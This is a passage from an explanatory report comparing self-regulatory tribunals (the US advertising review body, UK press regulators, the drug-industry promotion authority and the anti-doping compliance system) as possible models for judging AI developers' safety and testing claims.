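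- records identifying the version that the tester examined and the version that customers use, including the safeguards on each;
- the date on which the public first got access, with an explanation if that was a "preview", the point that was in dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

NAD would then have to decide how much evidence was enough. It considers, among other things, the consequences of a false claim and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. The possible harm from biological misuse would justify a demanding standard. Expert opinion might help less, because specialists could disagree about which tests are adequate. NAD could also decline the case if it found the claim too technical to analyse.

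If it went ahead, NAD could find that Norwell had substantiated the claim, or that the sentence was literally true but misleading. The sentence could mislead if the tester had only two days with an early version, or if the tests went badly, since readers would assume that a model advertised as "tested" had passed. In that case, NAD would recommend that Norwell disclose the missing facts or drop the claim. If the tester turned out to be a Norwell subsidiary, or started work after the launch, the claim would fail. If Norwell deleted the sentence during the case, NAD would not rule on it.

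A win for Norwell would establish that an outside body had run relevant tests before release and that the page had not misled readers about them. The panel would not have decided whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous capability, whether the safeguards would stop a determined user, or whether Norwell should have released the model. Readers would learn just as little about the model from a loss. Norwell might have tested it thoroughly with its own staff and lost over the word "independently", while a rival that had done no testing and claimed none would have given the panel no testing claim to review.

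## Why did the UK's press complaints body collapse, and what replaced it?

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) was the British newspaper industry's tribunal from 1991 to 2014. An advertiser that defies its tribunal may have to answer to a regulator, but publishers that defied the PCC had no regulator to answer to. Publishers paid for the PCC, editors wrote its code, and any publisher could leave. It lasted twenty years on those terms, then lost its authority within months when it emerged that a newspaper it had failed to find at fault had been listening to people's voicemail on a large scale.

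### A tribunal created under threat

The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) replaced the Press Council, an older complaints body that had lost the confidence of politicians and newspapers. In 1989, after a series of stories that intruded on people's private lives, the Home Office minister David Mellor warned that the popular press was "drinking in the last chance saloon". A committee under the lawyer David Calcutt recommended in 1990 giving the industry 18 months to show it could regulate itself, with a statutory tribunal to follow if it failed. The industry had the PCC running by January 1991.

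Calcutt reviewed the Press Complaints Commission in 1993, concluded that it was not effective and called for a statutory tribunal. Ministers declined to create one, which gave publishers good reason to doubt that they ever would. The Political Quarterly describes a series of inquiries that recommended ever greater powers and independence for the press's own body but still relied on self-regulation.

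Publishers paid a levy to a finance board, which funded the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) and appointed its chair. In the PCC's later years, seven of its 17 members were editors and the rest came from outside the press. When a reader complained, PCC staff usually tried to negotiate a correction, an apology or a change to the online article. This was free for the reader and often gave them what they wanted. But a settlement included no finding that the newspaper had broken the code, so a newspaper could settle similar complaints year after year without building up a record of breaches.

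If negotiation failed, the PCC could rule on the complaint. Its main sanction was to make the newspaper print the ruling. It could not fine a publisher or compel anyone to produce documents.

### The phone-hacking report

In January 2007 a court jailed Clive Goodman, royal editor of the *News of the World*, and the private investigator Glenn Mulcaire for intercepting voicemail messages. The newspaper maintained that no other journalist on its staff was involved, and a PCC inquiry that year did not show otherwise. In July 2009 the *Guardian* reported that the newspaper's owner had paid more than £1 million to settle claims by other victims, which suggested the practice was widespread.

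The PCC then considered whether the *News of the World* had misled it in 2007. It had no power to search the newspaper's files, so it relied heavily on what the newspaper and others were willing to tell it. In its November 2009 report, the PCC said it had found no evidence that the newspaper had materially misled it, and criticised the *Guardian*'s reporting. Lionel Barber, then editor of the *Financial Times*, later told a public inquiry that this criticism was a serious misstep and that the PCC had lost its credibility as a result.

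The PCC had no means of finding out whether the accusation was true. It could have reported this, but it gave the accused newspaper a favourable finding that it could not properly support, and rebuked the newspaper that had the story right.

The PCC also could not stop a publisher from withdrawing. In January 2011 Northern and Shell, publisher of the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star* and *OK!* magazine, stopped paying the levy, and the PCC stopped handling complaints about its titles. Readers of two national dailies then had no tribunal to complain to. The company's owner, Richard Desmond, told the inquiry that people hostile to his company had been running the PCC. His complaint was self-serving, but his competitors' editors did sit on the panel.

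In July 2011 the *Guardian* reported that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. Within days the newspaper closed, the PCC withdrew its 2009 report and the prime minister announced a public inquiry under the judge Sir Brian Leveson.

### What Leveson found and proposed

The Leveson Inquiry sat for sixteen months, heard 337 witnesses and produced a report of more than a million words, according to Street and colleagues. It found that journalists had systematically abused the code and that the PCC had been unable to control them. Leveson was equally critical of what the PCC had claimed to be, writing that it "gave the public a false impression of what it could do" and had never acknowledged the limits of its powers (quoted on the media-law blog Inforrm, 2012). Politicians and the public had taken the PCC for a regulator, when it was a complaints-handling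 body.

Leveson proposed that the newspaper industry, not the government, set up a regulator that publishers could choose to join. A separate body would check the regulator against published criteria. He wanted a statute to provide for this check and suggested that Ofcom, the communications regulator, carry it out. The main political parties settled instead on a Royal Charter, a formal grant that the monarch issues on ministers' advice. The Charter of October 2013 created the Press Recognition Panel, which began work a year later.

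The Charter's 29 criteria address most of the PCC's faults. Among other things, a recognised regulator must have:

- a board with a majority of members independent of the press and no serving editors;
- power to investigate serious or systemic breaches on its own initiative;
- power to direct where a correction or an apology appears;
- power to fine a publisher up to 1% of a publication's turnover, to a maximum of £1 million;
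- an arbitration service that lets people bring legal claims against a newspaper cheaply, without going to court.

The Panel has four functions, according to the recruitment firm Green Park: deciding regulators' applications for recognition, reviewing the regulators it has recognised, withdrawing recognition, and reporting on whether the system is working. It does not rule on newspaper stories.

### The incentive that ministers never switched on

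Membership was voluntary, so publishers needed a reason to join. Parliament wrote one into section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013, which would have changed who pays the legal costs when someone sues a newspaper for libel, invasion of privacy or similar wrongs. In England the loser normally pays most of the winner's costs. Under section 40, a publisher outside any recognised regulator would normally have paid both sides' costs even if it won, because it had denied the claimant cheap arbitration. A publisher that had joined would normally not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost. Judges could have departed from either rule where that was just and equitable.

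Publishers objected, correctly, that a newspaper could print a true story, defend it successfully and still face a ruinous legal bill. Supporters replied, also correctly, that any publisher could avoid the risk by joining a recognised regulator or setting one up. The publishers' point was especially strong for small local newspapers, because a single bill could close them and the threat of one might be enough to make them drop a story.

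Parliament let ministers decide when section 40 would take effect, and none ever brought it into force. The section also had no practical use until there was a recognised regulator, and there was none until October 2016, more than three years after the Act. By then much of the anger over phone hacking had faded and the publishers had set up their own body. The government held a consultation, the Conservatives promised repeal in their 2017 manifesto, and in 2018 ministers confirmed they would not bring the section into force.

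The Media Act 2024 repealed section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Parliament passed the Act in May, days before it dissolved for a general election. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* welcomes the repeal, and Lord Faulks, IPSO's chair at the time, says that publishers "cannot be forced into state-backed regulation of the press".

A companion measure did take effect, in 2015. It lets courts award extra damages against publishers that don't belong to a recognised regulator and show outrageous disregard for a claimant's rights. The large newspaper groups still didn't join one, perhaps because they expected courts to award such damages very rarely.

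### Two successors

Most large publishers set up the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which replaced the Press Complaints Commission in September 2014. IPSO has never applied for recognition from the Press Recognition Panel, which has so far recognised only one regulator, a smaller body called IMPRESS. A publishers' trade association challenged that recognition in the High Court and lost in 2017.

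| | IPSO | IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Most of the large newspaper groups, along with magazine and local publishers | Mostly small, local and online publishers; no large national newspaper group |
| Funding | Publishers, through a company they control; turnover of £2.98 million in 2024 | In its early years, mostly a charity funded by the family trust of Max Mosley, a privacy campaigner; also members' fees |
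| Appointments | An appointments panel chooses the Board, which appoints the Complaints Committee; people from the industry hold a minority of seats on each | An appointments panel chooses the board; serving editors cannot sit on it |
| Investigations | Power to open a "standards investigation" into a publisher | Power to investigate serious or systemic breaches |
| Fines | Up to £1 million | Up to 1% of turnover, to a maximum of £1 million |
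| Use of these powers | No standards investigation and no fine since 2014 | Untested against a large publisher |
| Recognition | None | Since October 2016 |

The Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) renewed IMPRESS's recognition and noted that IPSO does not currently meet the criteria.

Opponents of each body can criticize its funding. Mosley had won a privacy case against the *News of the World* in 2008, so publishers could say that IMPRESS depended on money from a man with a grievance against newspapers. IPSO depends on money from the newspapers it judges. John Witherow, listed as a Board member in IPSO's 2024 report, chairs Times Media, whose titles IPSO regulates. Board members do not decide complaints, but they appoint the people who do.

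### Has IPSO repeated the PCC's faults?

Critics usually start with how few complaints succeed. Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* reports that IPSO received 6,534 complaints that year, investigated 555 and upheld 53, fewer than one in a hundred of those received. IPSO itself says that 68% of the complaints it investigated ended favourably for the complainant.

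Both figures are arithmetically correct. IPSO upheld 53 complaints and another 193 were settled, for a total of 246 favourable outcomes. Of the 555 complaints investigated, 191 duplicated a lead complaint, so IPSO's percentage must be out of the remaining 364. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) reports that upheld and settled complaints together make up less than 4% of all complaints recorded. It also gives the number upheld in earlier years, which was 52 in 2023 and 43 in 2024.

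The low rate is weak evidence of bias, because many people complain about articles that upset them whether or not the code forbids them. One *Sun* headline drew more than 1,000 complaints in 2024, and IPSO investigated none of them because the family concerned had not complained or given permission. IPSO also rules against its largest members. In 2023 it upheld a complaint about a *Sun* column on the Duchess of Sussex that had drawn over 25,000 complaints. In 2025 it found 12 breaches by the *Telegraph* titles, two of them over a false claim that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant.

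IPSO's unused powers are harder to excuse, because Leveson's main criticism of its predecessor, the PCC, was that it dealt with complaints one at a time and never regulated the industry. IPSO has had the power to investigate a publisher's overall standards since it opened, but has never used it. It can fine a publisher only after such an investigation, so it has never issued a fine.

*Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026) attributes this partly to the publishers setting the threshold for an investigation too high. The paper was written for Hacked Off, which campaigns for people harmed by the press. It says IPSO can investigate only breaches that are both serious and systemic, whereas Leveson's criteria require only one or the other. Press Gazette describes the test more loosely, as "serious and/or systematic". Under either version, IPSO has had at least one plausible case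 to investigate.

In 2024 the *Jewish Chronicle* removed a series of articles about the war in Gaza by a freelance journalist and apologised for them, after doubts arose about their truth. IPSO looked into the matter and worked with the newspaper on its standards in the first half of 2025. It was satisfied that the newspaper had acted decisively once people raised concerns, and it did not open a standards investigation. This may have been a sensible use of a small staff, but it meant that no panel heard evidence or made findings on how the articles got into print. IPSO announced in 2025 that it had recruited nine new members for the panel that would hear such investigations, although the panel has never had a case.

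IPSO has kept some of the PCC's other practices. Its investigations still most often end in settlement, and a settled complaint still produces no finding of a breach. IPSO can direct a newspaper to print a correction but cannot make it apologise. The Press Recognition Panel's *New report* (2024) found that IPSO received more complaints than the PCC but spent no more, after inflation, and that its complaints team of seven was no larger.

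IPSO disputes this picture. Its *Response to Press Recognition Panel's annual report* (2021) accused the Panel of uncritically repeating incomplete and sometimes misleading claims from third parties. In a 2023 external review, Sir Bill Jeffrey, a former senior civil servant, found IPSO "well-led and managed" and thought it had influenced the industry for the better. Since 2018, IPSO has also required national newspapers to offer low-cost arbitration, which the PCC never did. The Panel is not a neutral observer either, since its own system has failed to attract the publishers that IPSO has.

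### The case against state-backed recognition

Publishers object to recognition mainly on principle. Newspapers report on ministers, and the monarch granted the Charter on ministers' advice. If the law rewards publishers for joining a recognised regulator, whoever writes the criteria has some power over newspapers, and a future government might use it. IPSO's 2024 report describes section 40 as a possible legal mechanism for the state "to influence or control the press".

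Defenders of the Charter reply that its criteria concern how a regulator works, not what newspapers may print, and that changing them takes a two-thirds majority in each House of Parliament. But the two-thirds requirement rests on an ordinary Act, which a later Parliament could repeal by a simple majority.

The press freedom argument was strongest against section 40, which would have made it expensive for publishers to stay outside the system. It is weaker against recognition alone. Since section 40 was repealed, IPSO could have sought recognition without exposing any publisher to the costs penalty, or met the criteria without applying, but it has done neither. Publishers may sincerely object to any link with the state, or they may prefer a regulator they can influence, and their conduct so far is consistent with both.

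The argument over press regulation revived in 2026. In *Why Hugh Grant is the last person Burnham should listen to*, Dinnage (2026) called Grant's long campaign for tougher regulation an attempt to censor newspapers. A month later, *Democracy depends on a trusted press but self-regulation isn't working* (2026), an opinion article in PoliticsHome, declared IPSO unfit for purpose in its current form. In September, the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, was asked whether she would back press regulation and said the government was "not neutral" on protecting the public, according to Taylor's *Nandy says UK Government is 'not neutral' amid press regulation call* (2026). In October, the Press Recognition Panel asked for new evidence on how effective and independent press regulation is, in *PRP launches Call for Information* (2026).

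### When the defendants choose the judge

Since 2014, British publishers have been able to choose IPSO, IMPRESS or no outside regulator. Most of the large groups chose IPSO, while the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times*, the *Independent* and the *Evening Standard* handle complaints themselves. As a result, IMPRESS has almost no powerful members, although it passed an outside test of its independence. IPSO never sought to pass that test.

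IPSO fixed one of the PCC's defects by having its members sign contracts. In 2019 and again in 2024 they committed for five years, so a publisher that loses a case cannot stop paying the next month, as Northern and Shell did under the PCC. But at the end of each term IPSO has to agree its budget with the companies it has been judging, which gives even an honest regulator a reason to be cautious about imposing its first million-pound fine.

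The publishers' best argument was that keeping the state away from newspapers protects the public's ability to criticise the state. AI developers could not rely on this argument to the same extent, because it is hard to say the same of a company's tests for biological misuse. But a developer that disliked how a voluntary panel interpreted its safety framework could still leave, help set up a panel it preferred, or announce that it would judge itself, as publishers could. Section 40 was meant to make those choices expensive for publishers. It failed because it depended on ministers acting years after the scandal, against companies whose support they wanted.

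## How does the UK drug industry judge its own members' promotion?

The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) rules on complaints about how drug companies promote prescription medicines in the UK. Like IPSO, it is funded by the companies it judges, but a government regulator can act if a company leaves the scheme. Its best-known case began with a LinkedIn post and led the industry's trade association to impose a two-year suspension on Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drugs Saxenda and Wegovy.

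### A tribunal inside a trade association

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), which represents drug companies, has had a code on promotion since 1958. In 1993 it created the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to handle complaints separately from its other work, which includes lobbying. The separation is incomplete because the PMCPA is still legally a division of the ABPI, whose board appoints it. The PMCPA's chief executive answers to the ABPI's president on administration but not on decisions in cases, according to the opening chapter of the PMCPA's constitution, *1 Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority*.

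ABPI members pay PMCPA an annual levy, but PMCPA usually gets most of its income from charges on companies that lose cases, according to its *Administrative charges*. When a doctor or a member of the public complains, PMCPA collects a charge only if it finds a breach. So if money influences its rulings, it probably makes PMCPA more likely to find breaches, unlike at IPSO.

ABPI members must follow the code. Companies outside the association can agree to follow it and accept PMCPA's jurisdiction, and PMCPA keeps a list of those that do. A company that does neither answers only to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the government body that enforces the law on advertising medicines. The code includes the main legal rules and adds stricter ones. The ABPI must consult the MHRA before appointing PMCPA's chief executive or the independent members of the appeal board.

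### From complaint to published report

Anyone can complain, including rival companies and people who stay anonymous. The case preparation manager, a PMCPA official who takes no part in the ruling, identifies the relevant clauses of the code and asks the company for a full response.

PMCPA mostly judges what the two sides send in, though it can ask either side for more information and seek evidence from third parties. It describes itself as "not an investigatory body". The complainant must show that a breach is more likely than not, whereas at America's National Advertising Division the advertiser has to prove its claim.

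The Code of Practice Panel, made up of PMCPA staff and people they co-opt, makes the first ruling based on written material. Two members are enough to make a ruling, and neither side has a right to appear. Outside experts can advise the Panel but cannot vote, according to the PMCPA's chapter on Panel membership, *2 Code of Practice Panel*.

If the Panel finds a breach, the company has five working days to accept the ruling or give notice of appeal. A company that accepts must undertake to stop the activity at once and take all possible steps to avoid repeating it. Its managing director or chief executive must sign or authorise the undertaking. The company can usually continue the activity during an appeal, but the Panel may order a suspension if patients could be at risk or the breach is serious. PMCPA's *8 Code of Practice Panel* gives complainants a right of appeal too.

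The Code of Practice Appeal Board has a legally qualified chair and 16 other members, according to PMCPA's *3 Code of Practice Appeal Board*. Eight are independent: three doctors, two pharmacists, a nurse, a patients' representative and a lay member. The other eight are senior people from drug companies, and at least four of them are doctors. Independent members must be in the majority for every case. Both sides can appear and answer questions, but under PMCPA's *4 Code of Practice Appeal Board* they cannot bring new material to the hearing.

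The PMCPA then publishes a detailed report that names the company and gives the reasons for each ruling. The Appeal Board reviews every report before publication, even when nobody has appealed.

### What a losing company faces

A company pays a charge for each matter it loses. ABPI members pay £5,000 if they accept the Panel's ruling and £13,000 if they appeal and lose. Companies outside the ABPI pay £6,000 and £14,000. PMCPA stresses that the charges, which are meant to cover costs, "are not fines". PMCPA's *Sanctions* lists the heavier measures.

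| Measure | Who decides | What the company must do or accept |
|---|---|---|
| Undertaking and charge | Panel or Appeal Board | Stop the activity and pay for each matter lost |
| Advertisement in the medical press | Automatic for the most serious breaches, reprimands and corrective statements | Pay £4,000 towards the cost |
| Recovery of items | Appeal Board | Take back material it has handed out |
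| Corrective statement | Appeal Board | Publish a correction |
| Public reprimand | Appeal Board | Accept published criticism of its conduct |
| Compulsory audit | Appeal Board or ABPI Board | Open its procedures to PMCPA and pay up to £40,000 |
| Checking before publication | Appeal Board, after an audit | Submit promotional material to PMCPA for a set period |
| Suspension or expulsion | ABPI Board | Lose membership of the trade association |

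The ABPI Board cannot expel a company that never joined, but it can remove the company from the PMCPA's list and tell the MHRA that the industry no longer takes responsibility for it.

A company can also leave in the middle of a case, a weakness PMCPA (2026) acknowledged in an August consultation paper. The company still faces scrutiny from the MHRA, but the change can delay action on the complaint and leave PMCPA to pay for work already done. PMCPA proposed that a company remain liable for every complaint received before it gives notice, partly to deter companies from leaving because they dislike a ruling. If the ABPI's members approve, the new rules should take effect in early 2027.

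### The Novo Nordisk case

In June 2021 someone who claimed to be a UK health professional complained about a LinkedIn post in which a training company advertised a free webinar for pharmacists and others who wanted to open a weight-management service. The post did not mention Novo Nordisk, but the web page it linked to explained that the company had paid for the course and for a "patient group direction", a written authority that lets pharmacists and nurses supply a medicine without an individual prescription. The direction was for Saxenda, Novo Nordisk's daily weight-loss injection, which was then the only drug of its class available for obesity.

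In PMCPA's *CASE AUTH/3525/6/21*, Novo Nordisk "categorically refuted" the complaint. It said that the training company had made the first approach, that it had checked the slides only for accuracy, and that its lawyers had advised that the arrangement complied with the code. It also said it had wanted to make sure that clinics used Saxenda properly, after finding some that offered weight-loss services without adequate training.

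The company's own documents undermined this account. Under the contract, Novo Nordisk would pay up to £350,500 for up to 13,000 health professionals to take the course. Its representatives would attend the sessions and receive the names of delegates to follow up. By July 2021, 4,399 people had completed the training and 599 had activated the direction, which would otherwise have cost them £79 each.

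The Panel found eight breaches, including rulings that the training was disguised promotion and that the free direction was an inducement to supply Saxenda. It also found a breach of Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the whole industry. Novo Nordisk accepted the two rulings about failing to declare its sponsorship and appealed against the other six.

Novo Nordisk lost all six in September 2022. The Appeal Board noticed a slide headed "Pricing and Potential Profit" and four case studies titled "Suitable for Saxenda?", none of which considered another drug. At the hearing, Novo Nordisk conceded that the webinar would have broken the code if the company had made it itself. The Appeal Board concluded that the company seemed to have knowingly paid for something it could not do under its own name. It publicly reprimanded Novo Nordisk and reported it to the ABPI Board.

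Suspending a company required the votes of 75% of the ABPI Board. In October 2022 a majority wanted to suspend Novo Nordisk immediately but fell short of 75%, so the Board ordered an audit first. The audit did not reassure the Board, because the company appeared to be only then putting proper compliance systems in place. In March 2023 the members voting agreed unanimously to suspend it for two years, with two further audits and advance checks on its material.

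European Pharmaceutical Review reported that Novo Nordisk's two-year suspension from the ABPI was the eighth sanction of such severity in four decades. Pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension* reports that the ABPI added guidance on social media posts to its code in 2023.

The suspension did not stop Novo Nordisk from selling medicines in Britain, and the company became Europe's most valuable that same year. But the Royal College of Physicians (RCP) ended its corporate partnership with the company and began returning outstanding grants.

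After the November 2023 audit, the ABPI Board still doubted whether Novo Nordisk's global management had taken the case seriously enough. PMCPA also publicly reprimanded the company twice more during the audit period, according to Medical Dialogues' *Novo Nordisk regains membership in UK pharma body*. The October 2024 audit went better, and in March 2025 the Board voted unanimously to restore full membership without conditions.

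The charges alone would have been a weak deterrent. At the rates then in force, £3,500 for an accepted ruling and £12,000 for a lost appeal, eight matters would have cost Novo Nordisk £79,000, less than a quarter of the maximum value of the sponsorship contract. The audits and the suspension put far more pressure on the company, but they came late, since the Panel ruled about six months after the sponsorship was due to end in December 2021.

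### How a panel reads trial evidence

The code requires claims about a medicine to reflect all the current evidence fairly, and the company must be able to substantiate them. Promotional material must treat unsettled scientific questions in a balanced way. A panel applying these rules can ask whether the material claims more than the evidence supports, without having to decide which drug is best.

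In the Novo Nordisk case, one slide in the webinar compared the results of separate trials of three weight-loss drugs. Such comparisons are unreliable because a difference in results may be due to the trials' patients, length or methods rather than the drugs. The slide carried a warning about this, but the speaker's notes suggested that liraglutide, the active ingredient in Saxenda, might be the most effective of the three.

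The Panel and the Appeal Board both picked out this contrast. They also pointed out that the notes to the preceding slide described the side effects of the two competing drugs but not Saxenda's, although a later part of the course mentioned that 40% of people had some. One module had 21 slides on Saxenda, while the alternatives appeared on two slides in the whole webinar. The Appeal Board found the content unbalanced and misleading. It based this finding on the slides and notes, without reanalysing any trial.

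This was an easy scientific question. It is harder to settle a dispute between two companies' statisticians over which analysis of the same trial is correct. The Appeal Board is better placed than the Panel to do this because it cannot sit without at least two doctors. Either body can call in experts. If the experts are evenly divided, the burden of proof should favour the company whose claim is in dispute.

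Drug panels also have reference documents that an AI panel would lack. For each licensed medicine, the regulator agrees a summary of the approved uses, doses and known side effects, and the main trials follow a plan written in advance. A panel can compare an advertisement with the summary and the plan. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the framework and the tests were OpenAI's own, so a panel would have had no comparable outside document to check them against.

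### Rivals as judges

People from competing companies know the industry's usual practices, so they should be hard to mislead. Novo Nordisk argued on appeal that it was "routine industry practice" for sales representatives to attend sponsored events and follow up with delegates. A panel of outsiders might have struggled to judge that argument. The Appeal Board, which included drug-company executives, decided that the arrangement was not at arm's length. The published report doesn't show how much the executives contributed to that decision, and the independent members had the majority.

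Competitors can also gain from a ruling against a rival. Novo Nordisk suspected that the complaint was malicious and that someone behind it might be working with another drug company. The public cannot check this because PMCPA keeps complainants' names confidential. But the suspicion made little difference to the result, because the findings were based on a contract and slides that Novo Nordisk had supplied.

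The rules discourage companies from using PMCPA complaints just to hurt competitors. A company must first try to settle the dispute with its rival directly. If it then complains, it pays £5,000 for each allegation the Panel rejects, or £13,000 if it appeals and loses again. These charges are small for a large company that could protect a profitable drug by stopping a competitor's campaign. But doctors and patients still benefit from such a complaint if the competitor's claim is misleading.

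Rivals had the most power over Novo Nordisk at the last stage, when the ABPI Board voted on its suspension. The ABPI has since reduced that power. The Appeal Board now recommends suspension or expulsion, and PMCPA's *14 Code of Practice Appeal Board* requires the ABPI Board to ratify the recommendation unless it contains an error or is "manifestly disproportionate". The change also makes it harder for executives to protect a fellow member. That may matter more, given that the first vote to suspend Novo Nordisk fell short.

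Rivals have every reason to report a competitor's exaggerated trial results but little reason to report a practice they follow themselves, which is probably the more serious weakness of relying on them. Novo Nordisk told the Appeal Board that drug companies' sponsorship had paid for other free patient group directions and that this was "not uncommon". The complainant replied that the company had given no examples. If Novo Nordisk was right, its competitors had good reason not to report the practice.

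## How does sport judge the bodies that are meant to enforce its rules?

Most anti-doping rulings are against athletes, usually because a urine or blood sample contained a banned drug. A much smaller number are against organisations, such as a national anti-doping agency that tests too little or hides results. These cases are closer to judging an AI developer's safety process, because the tribunal has to decide whether an organisation did the checking it had promised.

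Both kinds apply the World Anti-Doping Code, a set of rules that sports bodies around the world have signed. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which governments and the Olympic movement fund jointly, writes the Code and monitors the signatories. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland, makes the final decision in most serious disputes.

Data from one Moscow laboratory has featured in rulings against both an anti-doping agency and individual athletes. In 2020 CAS ruled against Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, for failing to provide authentic data from the laboratory. In November 2026 CAS's anti-doping division sanctioned four Russian athletes partly on the basis of data from the same laboratory, according to the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers*.

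### The compliance procedure

The Code's signatories include the International Olympic Committee (IOC), the international federations that run each sport, and national anti-doping agencies. WADA's *International Standard for Code Compliance by Signatories* (2025) explains how WADA polices them. This version takes effect on 1 January 2027. WADA sends questionnaires, audits programmes and follows up tips from whistleblowers and journalists. It can therefore find faults that nobody has complained about, which Britain's drug-promotion authority, the PMCPA, is not set up to do.

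WADA classes each fault as critical, high priority or general, and the organisation then gets several chances to correct it.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action report | WADA staff | Up to 3 months to fix critical faults, 6 for high-priority ones and 9 for general ones |
| Final warning | WADA staff | Up to 3 more months |
| Review of the case | Compliance Review Committee | A further 4 months on a "watchlist" if the organisation has a convincing plan, or 9 if it must change rules or laws |
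| Formal allegation, with proposed penalties | WADA's Executive Committee | 21 days for the organisation to dispute it |
| Binding decision | Three CAS arbitrators | Normally within 3 months of the panel's appointment |

The Compliance Review Committee is meant to keep politics out of the decision to accuse. Its members must stand aside if they have a conflict of interest. The Executive Committee is more political, with five members from sport, five from governments and four independents, according to WADA. If it disagrees with the Compliance Review Committee, it must send the case back with its reasons before it can overrule them.

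If an organisation does not dispute the allegation in time, it is treated as having accepted it, and the proposed penalties take effect. If it does dispute the allegation, WADA must prove its case to CAS on the balance of probabilities. Each side nominates one arbitrator, and those two choose the panel's president. The disputed penalties do not take effect before the ruling unless CAS orders interim measures. Every other signatory must then enforce the result, so a country that loses at CAS faces the same penalties in swimming as in athletics.

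WADA treats penalties as a last resort, and an organisation that corrects its faults before the case reaches CAS normally avoids them. In May 2024, for example, WADA audited the anti-doping agency of Kenya, a leading country in distance running. It alleged non-compliance in September 2025 because several critical faults remained. *World Anti-Doping Agency declares Kenya non-compliant* (Kipkemoi, 2025) reported that the possible penalties went as far as the loss of Kenya's flag at international events. Kenya quickly produced a plan, and in October WADA moved it to the watchlist (WADA, 2025). Kenya then had until 2 March 2026, 22 months after the audit, to finish the work (Athletics Illustrated, 2025).

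That much patience makes sense for a testing programme that will run for decades, but it would work badly for a single decision to release an AI model. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the model was already public when the Midas Project complained, so a plan to fix OpenAI's procedures within nine months would not have affected that release. WADA has a fast track for urgent critical faults, and an AI tribunal would probably need to use something like it much more often.

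### How the rules narrow the technical questions

Anti-doping rules settle most of the scientific questions before a case starts. WADA publishes a list of banned substances and methods that all signatories must follow (World Rugby's *WADA publishes 2026 Prohibited List* (2025)). An athlete cannot argue to CAS that a listed drug is harmless or does not improve performance.

Only laboratories that WADA has accredited or approved may analyse the samples. Arbitrators presume that the laboratory followed the required methods, and an athlete who disputes this has to show a departure that could have caused the positive result. Under the Code's strict liability rule, athletes are responsible for a banned substance in their bodies whether or not they meant to take it. That usually leaves the arbitrators to decide how the drug got there and how careful the athlete was, which affect the length of the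 ban.

Under WADA's compliance standard, organisations have an "absolute" duty to comply, so good intentions are no defence, although negligence can affect the penalty. Many of the duties are easy to check, such as publishing the outcome of a doping case within 20 days of the decision.

Some AI safety pledges could work like this. If a developer promised to publish a model card on the day the public first got access to a model, a panel would need only two dates, and busy staff would be no excuse. Google's dispute with the British lawmakers over Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been short under such a rule. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute would have taken longer, because developers have no agreed test for long-range autonomy and no accredited laboratories to run one. Arbitrators would have had to do the work that WADA's scientists do when they draw up the list of banned substances and approve the tests.

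### The Russian laboratory data

WADA first declared RUSADA non-compliant in November 2015, after allegations of widespread state-sponsored doping. Its Executive Committee reinstated the agency in 2018 by nine votes to two, with one abstention (Busch, in *World Anti-Doping Agency lifts Russia suspension*). One condition was that Russia hand over unaltered data from the Moscow laboratory (Brooklyn Law School, *CAS reduces Russia Doping Sanctions, in Blow to Clean Athletes*). WADA wanted the data to identify athletes whose positive tests the laboratory had covered up.

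Russia missed the end-of-2018 deadline for handing over the data, but WADA collected it in January 2019 and didn't withdraw the reinstatement. The head of USADA, the American anti-doping agency, complained that the system "holds athletes strictly accountable but allows states to corrupt the Olympic Games". The complaint had some force, since athletes don't get a second deadline when they miss a test.

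Important parts of the data turned out to be false. According to Jiwani, in *WADA bans Russia from major global competitions for four years*, there were significant deletions or alterations in December 2018 and January 2019, just before the handover. WADA's investigators detected the changes because a whistleblower had given them an older copy of the laboratory's database. The changes affected 145 of the 298 athletes whose records interested them most. An AI tribunal that relied on a developer's own test logs would have difficulty detecting similar changes without a second copy from another source.

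On 9 December 2019, WADA's Executive Committee unanimously backed a four-year package of penalties. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the main penalties barred Russia from hosting major events during that time, from bidding for the 2032 Olympics, and from flying its flag at the Olympics or world championships. Russian athletes could compete only as neutrals, and only if they could show that they were not implicated in the scandal. RUSADA disputed the decision on 27 December, within the 21 days allowed, which sent the case to CAS (WADA (2019)).

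CAS ruled on 17 December 2020, more than a year after the Executive Committee's vote. Fifty other parties had intervened, including the IOC. The three arbitrators unanimously found RUSADA non-compliant because it had not secured the authentic data for WADA (CAS (2020)). But they cut the penalties from four years to two, citing proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport. They added that the reduction was not "any validation of the conduct of RUSADA or the Russian authorities", as quoted in Doping.nl's *CAS 2020/O/6689 World Anti-Doping Agency v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency* (2020).

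Play the Game (2020) reports that the bans on the flag, the anthem and hosting survived, and thought that even WADA's original package could be criticised as too lenient. USADA called the award a "weak, watered-down outcome". WADA considered appealing to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, but its lawyers unanimously advised that an appeal would serve no useful purpose. Sport Resolutions explains that the court reviews such awards mainly on procedural matters, such as jurisdiction and the composition of the panel.

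The critics were right that the penalties were mild. At the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, Russians competed under the initials of their Olympic committee, "ROC", and won 71 medals. But many of those athletes had been children when the Moscow laboratory was hiding positive tests, and a total ban would have punished them for what officials had done. The arbitrators had to choose between such a ban and a milder penalty that barely hurt the people responsible.

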